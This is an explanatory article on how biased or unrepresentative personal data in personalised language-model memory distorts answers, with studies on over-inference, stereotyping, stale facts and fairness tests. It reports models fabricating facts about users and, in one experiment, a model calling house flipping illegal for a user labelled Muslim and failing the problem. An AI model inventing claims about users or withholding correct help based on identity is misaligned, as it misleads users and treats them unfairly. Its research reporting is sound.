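# Biased and unrepresentative personal data in personalised language models: how it shapes outputs and how to audit for it

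## What counts as biased or unrepresentative personal data in a personalised model?

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce new text. A personalised language model also bases its answers on data about the user, such as a few lines typed into a settings page, notes from earlier conversations, emails, or a record of which answers the user liked. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all personalise in this sense. Personalisation saves users from repeating themselves and improves many answers. But an error or gap in the data can affect answers for months, even on very different subjects, often without the user noticing.

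In a personalised model, "biased data" covers several faults that need different tests and remedies. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly how the data reach the model.

### How a model comes to be personalised

Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the general case as a formula:

$$\hat{y} = M(\phi_p(x, A(\phi_q(x), D_u, k)))$$

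Here $x$ is the user's request and $D_u$ is the data the system holds on user $u$. The function $\phi_q$ turns the request into a search query. $A$ uses the query to pick material out of $D_u$ (the optional $k$ can set how many items), $\phi_p$ joins that material to the original request, and the model $M$ produces the answer $\hat{y}$. This notation helps distinguish errors in $D_u$ from poor selection by $A$ when $D_u$ is right, and both from faults in $M$.

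The simplest systems keep a user profile, a short summary of the user's attributes and preferences, and put all of it before every request without selecting the relevant parts. For example, a note that the user is vegetarian is included even when the question is about tax.

Larger stores need retrieval, the step that selects which stored memories the model sees for a given request. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a comparison of memory systems, notes that putting the entire conversation history into the input rules out retrieval errors but strains the model's attention, while retrieval supplies only a handful of top-ranked passages. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's account of personalisation in Gemini, Venkatachary (2026) puts the model's input limit at a million tokens (fragments of words) and notes that one user's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude, in which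 case the model can't take them all in at once.

Training on feedback, by contrast, changes $M$ itself. Users rate answers or choose between two of them. The developer uses this feedback to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then uses the scores to adjust the language model. In principle a developer could do this separately for each person, but that takes a lot of data from each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish user-level personalisation from a persona level, which sorts users into types, and a global level, which fits the general public.

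An assistant almost never retrains itself on a user as they chat, according to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen. Instead, the application sends its notes about the user to the model with each message, and the model's parameters don't change. OpenAI and Google do use some conversations to train their models, but any one user's conversations are a tiny share of the training data.

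### The memory cycle

In these products, memory means notes or excerpts from past conversations that a system stores and later adds to the model's input. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, divides the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. A slightly finer division has five steps: write, store, retrieve, answer and update.

The writing step loses the most information. A forty-turn conversation can become one sentence, and the system usually chooses what that sentence records. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT had started 96% of the 2,050 memories they examined without a detectable request from the user. The system then stores the note, often separately from the original conversation. It compares each new request with the stored notes, commonly using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of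 similar meaning close together. The model answers with the selected notes in its context. Afterwards, the system may add, merge, rewrite or delete notes.

Loomba and Leong describe how one mistake can persist across conversations. A user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system wrongly records that the user is no longer allergic. If the user doesn't mention the allergy in the next conversation, the error goes uncorrected and continues to affect restaurant suggestions.

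Updating sometimes corrects such errors, but it can also introduce new ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents that could choose to keep, delete or merge records mostly kept them whole, and did better than agents that had to merge them. This contradicts a common assumption among designers that rewriting notes after every interaction does no harm. The notes were about how to carry out tasks, not about people, so the result applies to user profiles only by analogy. However, the mechanism, in which summaries of summaries drift from the original, does not obviously depend on the subject.

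### Memory in the main assistants in late 2026

ChatGPT has two memory systems. The older one keeps a list of separate saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced the newer one in June 2026. It runs in the background, combining many past chats into one picture of the user and updating that picture over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note about a past trip. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT searches the history only when relevant context seems likely to improve a reply. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave things out, and the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped the answer.

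Claude saves memory as individual topics during a conversation, and on paid plans it can also search past chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says memory is on by default for individual plans. Memory excludes health, race, religion, politics and gender identity unless the user opts in, and it always excludes a few items, such as immigration status and criminal history. With both Claude and ChatGPT, a memory can remain after the user deletes the conversation it came from, so an embarrassing or misleading chat may still affect later responses.

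Gemini draws on the widest range of material. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes a memory of past chats that is on by default and a tool for importing memories from rival assistants, which will presumably also import any mistakes in those memories. A separate feature, Personal Intelligence, is off until the user connects other Google services, where much of the material was never addressed to an assistant. In March 2026 Google listed these services as Workspace (Gmail, Calendar and Drive), Photos, YouTube history and data from Search, Maps and Shopping.

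Microsoft Copilot infers memories from chats and can also use work data and profile information. According to Microsoft's support page, it saves memories by default, merges related ones and updates outdated ones.

### Five faults in the data

Suppose a bookkeeper called Dana has worked for building firms for nineteen years. Her assistant has stored fifty of her conversations. Ten come from ordinary life, and the other forty come from April and May, when she was out of work and asked about benefit claims, CVs, very cheap dinners and how to get back to sleep at four in the morning. In June she found a job and went back to using the assistant occasionally.

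The store holds too little data about most of Dana's life. When she asks in November for a week away with her sister, its only note on travel is about a free day out in May. Researchers call the general problem cold start. It causes harm when retrieval finds that single note and the model treats it as evidence that Dana prefers free days out. Sparse data need not cause harm, since a system with no relevant data about a user can give the answer it would give anyone.

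The data are also a one-sided sample. Even if every note from the spring is true, four in five of all the notes come from two months of a forty-four-year life. If the system retrieved five notes regardless of topic, an average of four would date from her unemployment. Collecting more data would not fix this if they came from similar periods, and people may well use an assistant more when something has gone wrong. Google has seen milder versions of this problem in its own testing. Venkatachary reports "tunnel vision", such as letting a fondness for coffee shops dominate the itinerary for a trip to Australia, and suggestions of an anniversary dinner with a partner who has left.

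Personal data can also include attributes that the system has wrongly inferred. From Dana's questions, it might record that she has a low income, suffers from anxiety and is new to her profession, though she said none of this. Asserting things about a user that the evidence does not support is called over-inference, and the next section covers how often it happens. Google's examples show how plausible these errors can seem. A receipt for heavy metal tickets suggests that the user is a fan, though the tickets were a present for a brother. Hundreds of photos taken at a golf course suggest that the user is a golfer, but Woodward (2026) explains in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that the user loves a son who plays. Wrong inferences also matter legally. Loomba and Leong point out that European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and that California's privacy law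 counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information.

A record of a prejudice the user has expressed may be accurate and still count as biased data. For example, a landlord might complain in several chats that tenants of a certain nationality never pay. The system stores the complaint as background, and a month later the landlord asks it to compare two applicants. The note would pass an accuracy check, but it becomes a fault when the system uses it against somebody else.

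The last fault lies in the population of users, not in any one person's file. Suppose 97 of every 100 people whose choices train a reward model prefer short, cheerful answers, and the other three prefer long ones that explain what is uncertain. Training on the pooled choices will favour short, cheerful answers. Those three users have a low support rate, meaning their pattern of preferences is rare in the training population, and they may keep getting short, cheerful answers even when their own profiles are complete and correct. In the formula, this fault belongs to $M$, while the other four belong to $D_u$.

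### Bias from the data and bias already in the model

Removing all personal data would not make a model fair. Before any personalisation, the base model has already learned from its training text to associate groups of people with particular jobs, abilities and tastes. These associations affect the output only when something in the input signals that a person belongs to a group. The signal can be a name, a dialect, a past conversation or an explicit statement, and memory supplies many such signals.

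A first name is the clearest example. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines names because assistants store them and because language models are known to carry demographic biases linked to them. The stored name is correct and useful for filling in a form, but once in memory it can also accompany a request for career advice, where the user would never have thought to mention it. OpenAI explains that, when the chat history setting is on, ChatGPT can use the name on the account where that seems relevant, even if the user never typed it into a chat.

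The two kinds of bias can also combine. A system could wrongly record "low income" based on Dana's spring conversations, and the model could then apply whatever it has learned about people on low incomes, perhaps giving simpler explanations or less ambitious job suggestions. Correcting the note would fix the answers Dana gets, but the association would remain in the model and could affect other users whose notes contain the same words, including users whose notes are accurate.

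### Harm to the user and harm to other people

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* uses the term "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the user who is talking to the model. Most earlier work on algorithmic fairness dealt with third-person fairness, which concerns people whom a model judges or describes for someone else, such as job candidates. The paper shifts attention to the user because of how people use chatbots, noting that they may use one to write their own CVs more often than to screen other people's.

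If Dana's notes lead to worse advice, she is the one harmed, and she can check the notes in her settings. The landlord's applicants are third parties, and they are worse off in one respect, because they have no account and can't see or correct his stored history. The landlord has little reason to complain, since he gets the answer he hoped for.

### When a different answer is fair

Personalised models are meant to give different people different answers, so a difference alone does not show that a model is unfair. Adapting to a personal attribute is part of answering well if changing that attribute would change the right answer. If the right answer would stay the same but the model's answer changes, the model is treating people unfairly.

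The test closely resembles counterfactual fairness, which *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023), an overview, describes as imagining the same case with a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, switched. Applied strictly, counterfactual fairness would count any resulting change in the output as a failure. That is too strict for a personalised model, where we also have to ask what the right answer would have been.

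Suppose Dana asks what salary to request, and states the post, the city, the size of the firm, her nineteen years of experience and her certificates. Her sex should not change the figure. She has already given every relevant qualification, so no one can defend a lower figure by saying that her sex stood in for missing facts, as age might for experience. Employers do pay women less, so a lower figure may be a realistic prediction of what she will be offered, but as advice on what to ask for, it would help to keep the pay gap open.

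Suppose a user reports chest pain on climbing stairs. The likely causes and the urgency differ between a person of 25 and a person of 70. Giving both the same answer would serve at least one of them badly, so a model that has the user's correct age should use it. But if the system guesses the age from a fondness for old songs and gets it wrong, the answer could do more damage than one given with no age at all, even though the model is right to take age into account.

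Film recommendations are a harder case, and reasonable people disagree about them. Suppose the store shows that a user is a 68-year-old woman but has nothing about what she watches. Taste varies with age and sex on average, so using them may well produce a list she likes better than a generic one. Sorting users into personas is a recognised way to handle sparse data, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as effective for users a system knows little about. But the recommendations would then be based on the average taste of her demographic rather than her own. If she picks from that list, her choices will seem to confirm that it suits her, and the system may never show her the science fiction she would have loved.

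The test does not settle this case, because the right answer depends only on her taste, which nobody knows. The case gets easier once she has named a few films she likes, because her age then adds much less information. Until then, giving her a varied list or asking what she likes seems safer, though some users would find either a nuisance. An auditor who counts every difference between two people's film lists as bias will find far more bias than one who counts only differences that conflict with the users' stated tastes.

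## How does a model form a wrong picture of a user?

A system with little data about a user can leave the gaps open or fill them with what is usual for similar people. Filling them often works, and might well give the 68-year-old woman a film list she likes. But most of the errors affect people who differ from their group.

### Why sparse data pull a user towards the average

Suppose 70% of the people in some job live in a city, but one user with that job lives in a village. A system that has only her job title should put the chance that she lives in a city at 70%. Then she mentions her dog. If 20% of the people in this job who live in a city have a dog, and 40% of the others do, then out of 1,000 people in the job, 140 live in a city and have a dog, and 120 live elsewhere and have a dog. The estimate falls only to 140 out of 260, or 54%.

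Next she mentions that she drives to work, which is also half as likely among the city people (and, to keep the sums simple, has no connection with owning a dog). That lowers the estimate to 37%. In terms of odds, the system starts at 70 to 30 and halves the odds with each fact:

$$\frac{70}{30}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.58, \qquad \frac{0.58}{1+0.58}\approx 37\%$$

So even a system that reasons perfectly would still guess "city" after the first fact. After two facts that support the right answer, it would still assign the wrong one a probability of more than one in three.

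Each of these estimates is correct. Among people in the job who have a dog, 54% do live in a city. The system makes a mistake when it turns that 54% into the note "lives in a city", with no probability attached. If it wrote that note for all 1,000 people based only on their job, it would be correct for 700 and wrong for the 300 who differ from most of their colleagues.

When a system has little data about a user, its estimates stay close to the average for all users. More data help only if they are separate pieces of evidence, and a lot of data from one bad period can push an estimate much too far from the average. Most of the stored conversations of Dana, the bookkeeper, date from two months of unemployment. Suppose one user in five has a persistently low income, and each of five questions Dana asked in April is twice as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. If the system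 counts the questions as five independent facts, its estimate of the probability that she has a persistently low income rises from 20% to 89%. But if she asked all five because she had lost her job, they are worth about as much as one fact, which would raise the estimate only to 33%.

Language models learn from their training text which attributes tend to go together, without carrying out this arithmetic explicitly, and they sometimes fall back on a default even when they have better data. In *FinPerMA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the full conversation histories of simulated investors, then asked multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matched a particular kind of error. For every model, the most common error was what the researchers call the "zero-memory default", apparently the answer that would suit an investor the model had no information about. GPT-5.6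 Sol also stood out for "single-signal over-inference", or concluding too much from one remark.

### How often models invent facts about users

A model that helps an employee write an email requesting sick leave could infer her role at work and something about her health (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 2026).

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often such inferences go beyond the evidence. Their benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 personas, or fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model sees only three facts that the persona has revealed. One persona, Alex Chen, works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat called Pixel that knocked over a cup of coffee. Twelve models carried out six tasks for each persona, such as writing a dating profile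 or choosing a birthday present. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then picked out every claim about the user, 143,616 in all, and sorted them into four categories:

- **Grounded** claims restate a revealed fact, such as that Alex enjoys rock climbing.
- **Reasonable** claims go one common-sense step further. A user who was still watching anime at four in the morning might be a night owl.
- **Stereotype** claims rest on associations with a group. An example is that Alex's apartment has a modern and functional design, which the model could get only from the job.
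- **Fabricated** claims have no basis in the evidence, such as that Alex is looking for a partner with a passion for adventure.

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two categories:

$$\text{over-inference rate} = \frac{\text{stereotype claims} + \text{fabricated claims}}{\text{all claims about the user}}$$

The rate of over-inference averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.5's rate was 39%. A person who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

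On average, 10.5% of claims were stereotypes and 31.1% were fabrications, so reliance on group averages seems to explain only about a quarter of these errors. The true share may be higher, because the judge counted "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants" as pure invention, though it also fairly describes an average home. Filling a gap with what is usual for people in general is much the same as filling it with what is usual for engineers.

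The rate depended heavily on the task. These are the percentages of claims in each category, pooled across all twelve models:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0 | 27.2 | 19.8 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0 | 39.8 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0 | 38.2 | 9.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
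| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0 | 35.3 | 10.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0 | 37.5 | 4.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0 | 32.9 | 8.8 | 18.3 | 27.0 |

A model can use a stated hobby to choose a gift without guessing, such as a chalk bag for a climber. But a letter of recommendation has to mention achievements. Three casual remarks about a job, a hobby and a cat contained none, so the models made them up.

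The 41.6% figure is not an estimate of how often an assistant invents facts in everyday use. The instructions told the models to be "specific and personalized", and one task asks what the model thinks the user's home looks like, which is an open invitation to guess. Sun and colleagues accept that their rates are an upper bound for tasks of this kind. The gift task is closer to an ordinary request, and there more than a quarter of the claims still went beyond the evidence. The setting clearly matters, because when the researchers simply asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the listed claims incorrect. (The models' own estimates of how much they over-infer are a poor way to compare one model with another.)

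### Typical and untypical users

Of the 150 personas, 50 fit common expectations of their occupation or demographic group (stereotypical), 50 defy them (counter-stereotypical) and 50 are neutral. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for the stereotypical personas, 43.9% for the neutral ones and 37.0% for the counter-stereotypical ones. All twelve models over-inferred more about the stereotypical personas than about the counter-stereotypical ones.

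A model could make more false statements about unusual users even though its rate of unsupported claims is lower for them, because the rate counts unsupported claims whether or not they are true. A stereotyped guess is often correct about a stereotypical person but often wrong about somebody else.

The lower rate probably reflects which facts the model was given. Derek Park, one of the counter-stereotypical personas, mentions in his three facts that a pupil of his has learned to tie their shoes, that he has knitted his girlfriend a scarf and that he has lifted 500 pounds. No single stereotype fits all of that, so the model has less to extrapolate from. Across the whole group, stereotype claims fell from 12.7% to 7.6%, which accounts for about two thirds of the gap. A user whose first few remarks all look typical, like the village dweller before she mentions her dog, doesn't have this protection.

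### How inferences pile up

In a small pilot on longer conversations, Sun and colleagues also had each model keep a written memory of a persona over eight rounds and update it after every message. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed at about 15. The five models whose memories grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries per round.

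The pilot can't show how fast memories grow in real products, because it used only two personas and its instructions told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. It seems more telling that the researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it, although the instructions allowed this. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept that entry after the seventh, in which the persona described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

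Once an inference is in the memory, it can look just like something the user said. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests whether models hold back personal facts when using them would be inappropriate, reports that GPT-5.5 appeared to treat everything in its own written memory as safe to reuse. It scored 75.4% for restraint with the long conversation history in its input and 71.0% with the written memory. The test used true facts about the user, but a model would presumably reuse false ones just as easily, because a bare note doesn't show where it came from.

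Users seem to mind wrong inferences more than inference itself. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that draws inferences about users from their exported ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users judged 215 inferences about themselves. They were more often curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, usually because it misrepresented them or because they did not want the system to have or use it. The inferences came from this tool, not ChatGPT's own memory, so the study doesn't measure how accurate that memory is.

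### Inference that the model never writes down

A user can read and correct a stored note. But a model can also respond to cues of group membership without recording anything, and researchers have to examine the model's internals to detect that.

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. For each possible label $c$, such as "male" or "female", it computes a score:

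$$\text{score}_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w_c$ is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and $b_c$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and picks the label with the highest score. If such a simple sum can recover the user's gender, the activations must contain that information in a fairly accessible form. But a probe can't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

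Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes on the opening lines of conversations. The user stated an attribute in some openings ("I am a 16-year-old") and none in others, so the probes could also predict "no information". They then built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, the user introduces themselves and asks six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Social science research or an existing bias test associates some of these questions with a particular group. The researchers tested three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

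When users had not stated their demographic group, stereotyped topics greatly changed the probe's reading. In conversations about stereotypically Asian items, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, against 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet the models almost never named the stereotyped group when the user asked "What is my race?", so asking directly would rarely have revealed the inference. But when asked for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

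Stating an identity helped, but the probe could still predict the wrong group. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Gemma predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. On Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. For example, if a user says he is a man and then talks about designing clothes, the model's activations may look more like those for a woman by the end of the conversation.

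These figures need some caution because the stereotyped conversations contained six such items in a row, many more than most real chats would include. The probes were also unstable, and in neutral conversations the ones for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" as the user's age. Visible answers changed less than the probe results did. When the stated identity and the stereotype conflicted, only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often in its answers to indirect questions, and only for gender.

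### Does the internal signal go with different answers?

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this link in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of dialogues on the same topics. One version contained cues to the user's group, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration or of playground games, and the other had neutral remarks in their place. Neither version named the group. Every dialogue ended with the same request for five films. They used 50 pairs for each of nine kinds of cue.

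For each pair, the researchers subtracted the activations in the neutral dialogue from those in the cued one. They then divided the size of this difference by the size of the activations for the film request on its own:

$$s = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{cued}} - A_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{request alone}} \rVert}$$

The division makes layers comparable, because some have much larger activations than others. They took the measurement only at layers that an earlier test had shown to carry the cue's effect, then checked whether a larger $s$ went with a larger change in the films. They measured that change by how much the plot descriptions differed and by how many of the five films a classifier associated with the cued group.

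For the strongest cues, the two were closely correlated. The highest correlation was 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement), for cues that the user was Asian in Llama-3-8B. Cues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models. For cues that the user was Black, the correlation with the change in plot descriptions ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. Where the recommended films hardly changed, the correlations were mostly weak.

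White cues had no significant effect on the recommendations of any model. Perhaps the cues were too faint, or perhaps the models' default answers are already close to what they would give a white user. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, an auditor who tested only White cues would wrongly conclude that the models ignore race.

Real users give several cues at once, so Yan and colleagues also tested cues in pairs. Each pair changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each cue alone. For example, if a race cue and a gender cue each moved the list by 10 units, the two together would move it by about 12 to 14 units instead of 20. The effects may not add up partly because a list of five films has limited room for change. The changes in the model's activations combined more simply, roughly as a weighted sum of the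 two separate changes. Removing a cue's signal from the activations could weaken its influence, but sometimes also affected the other cue.

One problem with the design is that each cue about the user's identity also introduces a topic. After a chat about Kwanzaa, a model might suggest films about Black families because the conversation was about Black culture, without representing the user as Black. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of an inference about the user.

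### How much of this happens in real conversations?

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, studied more than 34,000 real conversations between people and language models, along with the participants' self-reported age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to infer seven such attributes from single conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models did better than chance but were still often wrong.

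The researchers then added questions about salary, benefits, law, medicine and politics after each conversation. Differences between demographic groups were often statistically significant but small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the most distant groups averaged about $360 a year and never exceeded $571. The subject of the conversation predicted the advice much better than demographic group did. Salary recommendations were higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after conversations about budgets or job searches.

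This weakens the case that models commonly form a hidden demographic profile and act on it. The earlier experiments packed stereotyped cues into every message, far more than an ordinary conversation contains. The finding also suggests that a model may give different answers without forming a picture of the user. Dana's questions about CVs could lower the salary a model suggests to her even if nothing in the model represents her as poor.

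However, different groups tend to talk about different topics. In one of the two collections, younger participants talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary figures on average. The study also tested only one conversation at a time. An assistant with memory can draw on dozens, which may reveal much more about a person, but the study did not measure how much more.

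### True facts that go out of date

Every note recorded about Dana in the spring could have been true when recorded and still mislead the system in November. *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) contrasts having had a bagel for breakfast, which is out of date by the next day, with working as a teacher, which may stay true for years. Other facts are harder to classify as short-lived or lasting. A routine consists of short-lived events that keep recurring, and a current project lasts until the next one replaces it.

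The wording of a remark often doesn't show how long it will stay true. "I'm cooking very cheap dinners" might describe a week before payday or a settled way of life. In the simulated histories that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh used, the same fact could be lasting for one user and temporary for another. A predictor that used only the remark's meaning could explain at most 36% of the variation in stability, and explaining the rest required the user's history.

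Many memory systems make no such distinction. They give a passing mention the same standing as a long-held habit, which *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) calls "preference flattening". How much this matters depends on what the system stores. Dash and colleagues found that only about 20% of the mental states in real ChatGPT memories were passing ones, such as emotions. The rest were more durable states, such as desires and intentions. But desires can lapse too, as Dana's desire for very cheap dinners did after two months.

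Users could correct old facts, but they seldom say when something has stopped being true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice anyway. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they broke a leg playing basketball. The user doesn't mention cycling, but a sensible assistant would stop suggesting it for the commute. In some of the benchmark's 400 scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute, such as where the user lives. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, as with the broken leg, a change in one part of the user's life undermines a fact about another.

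Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary language models, responded correctly 55.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 15.7% of the time. Results depended heavily on how the question was asked. When both remarks concerned the same attribute and the researchers asked directly whether the old fact still held, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 92% of cases. When the question assumed the old fact was still true, as in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", the model challenged the assumption in only 30%. Real requests often contain such assumptions. Later methods do better but still fail often. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) reports raising a score on STALE from 0.686 to 0.736 by repairing draft answers.

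A model can form a wrong picture of a user when its memory system keeps outdated notes. Chao and colleagues examined one such system, LightMem. When a new remark made an old note obsolete, LightMem found the old note in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of the notes it found as needing an update. Both versions therefore usually stayed in the store, and a later request could retrieve either or both.

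A model that retrieves both the current and outdated versions of a fact may answer with the outdated one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, its accuracy fell to 44.6%, and the larger Qwen3-14B's fell from 100% to 87.8%. In every new error, the model chose the outdated fact.

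Those percentages may not apply to personal data. The "outdated" facts were often true and the "new" ones false, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models may have favoured what they had learned in training over the newer facts. A model has no such prior knowledge of where Dana works. Still, the models were given the newer statement and the instructions explained the order, so retrieving the right note doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

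Condensing a user's history into a summary can make the model's picture of them less accurate. In the investor test, Wang and colleagues asked some questions immediately after a serious event, such as a market crash, that should have changed the investor's preferences. Memory systems that stored summaries often kept the factual details but lost the signs of what the investor now wanted. Retrieving passages from the original conversations could work better, and its advantage grew after such events.

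All these tests use simulated users, partly because real conversations seldom show when or why a preference changed. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, still uses generated conversations, but it collected 83,024 ratings from 160 people over 13 weeks and uses them to set how often, and how much, life events change its simulated users' preferences.

Keeping a user's data current can also conflict with avoiding over-inference. STALE rewards a system for drawing conclusions the user never stated, while MirageBench penalises many such conclusions. In one example from Chao and colleagues, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions a scorpion that came inside to escape the heat and hid in their boot. The system is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be on holiday. A system that infers this freely will discard more outdated facts and probably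 also invent more false ones. But if it relies only on what users state, it will keep recommending bicycle gear to someone with a broken leg.

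## How does that picture change the answers a user gets?

A single true fact about a user can make a model's answers worse. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*. They began the model's instructions with "You are a helpful assistant" and added a line naming one of 31 user identities, such as Muslim, senior citizen or physically disabled. For each identity, they gave the model the same exam questions, arithmetic problems and programming tasks, along with requests it should refuse.

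Both kinds of score varied with the user's stated identity. In one arithmetic problem, a man buys and repairs a house, and the model has to work out his profit. When the instructions identified the user as Muslim, the model wrote that flipping a house was illegal and could lead to fraud, and it failed to give the right answer.

Vijjini and colleagues summarised the variation in a personalisation bias score:

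$$PB = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\lVert f(u) - \mu \rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $f(u)$ holds the model's accuracy and safety scores for identity $u$, and $\mu$ is the average over all identities. The result is roughly the typical distance, in percentage points, between one identity's scores and the average. It ranged from 1.63 to 4.76 for the open models. A result of 0 would mean that every identity got the same scores, though those scores could all be low.

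Adding any identity lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the exam questions but raised GPT-4o's, so the experiment doesn't show that personal data always make a model less accurate.

Real assistants usually store more about a user than a one-word label. Later experiments used full profiles, retrieved memories and real past conversations. Besides accuracy, they covered the advice a model gives and the options it leaves out.

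### Lower accuracy

A profile can help a lot when the right answer depends on the person. *HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether models make the decisions that fit a particular character. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 64.9% of the time with retrieved memories alone, and 77.7% when it also had a profile of the character's personality and values.

The trouble comes when the answer has nothing to do with the user. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalised models sometimes answer factual questions in line with the user's history instead of the truth. One possible reason comes from *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models overuse memory. The models gave more attention to the retrieved memories than to the question itself, even after an adjustment for length. (Attention measures how heavily a model weights each part of its input, so this is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that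 the memories changed the answers.)

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Personalization Trap*, studied the problem with an emotional intelligence test designed for people. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model must choose what he is most likely to feel. The right answer is joy, but a model that has read about the user's life may choose pride or relief. Kevin is not the user, so the user's circumstances shouldn't matter. The researchers asked human reviewers to look for questions whose answers might reasonably differ between people of different backgrounds, and dropped nine of the 42 questions.

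They then wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 fictional users and put one at a time into the model's instructions as a memory. In one pair, the advantaged historian holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university and owns a Georgian townhouse. The disadvantaged one teaches at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay for research materials. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the 15 models:

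| Model | No memory | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six models did significantly better with the advantaged users, by between 1.3 and 5.2 points. Only Qwen2.5 7B did significantly better with the disadvantaged users. The gaps are small. Each of the 33 remaining questions is worth about three points, so with the disadvantaged users Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than one question on average, and DeepSeek-R1 lost between one and two.

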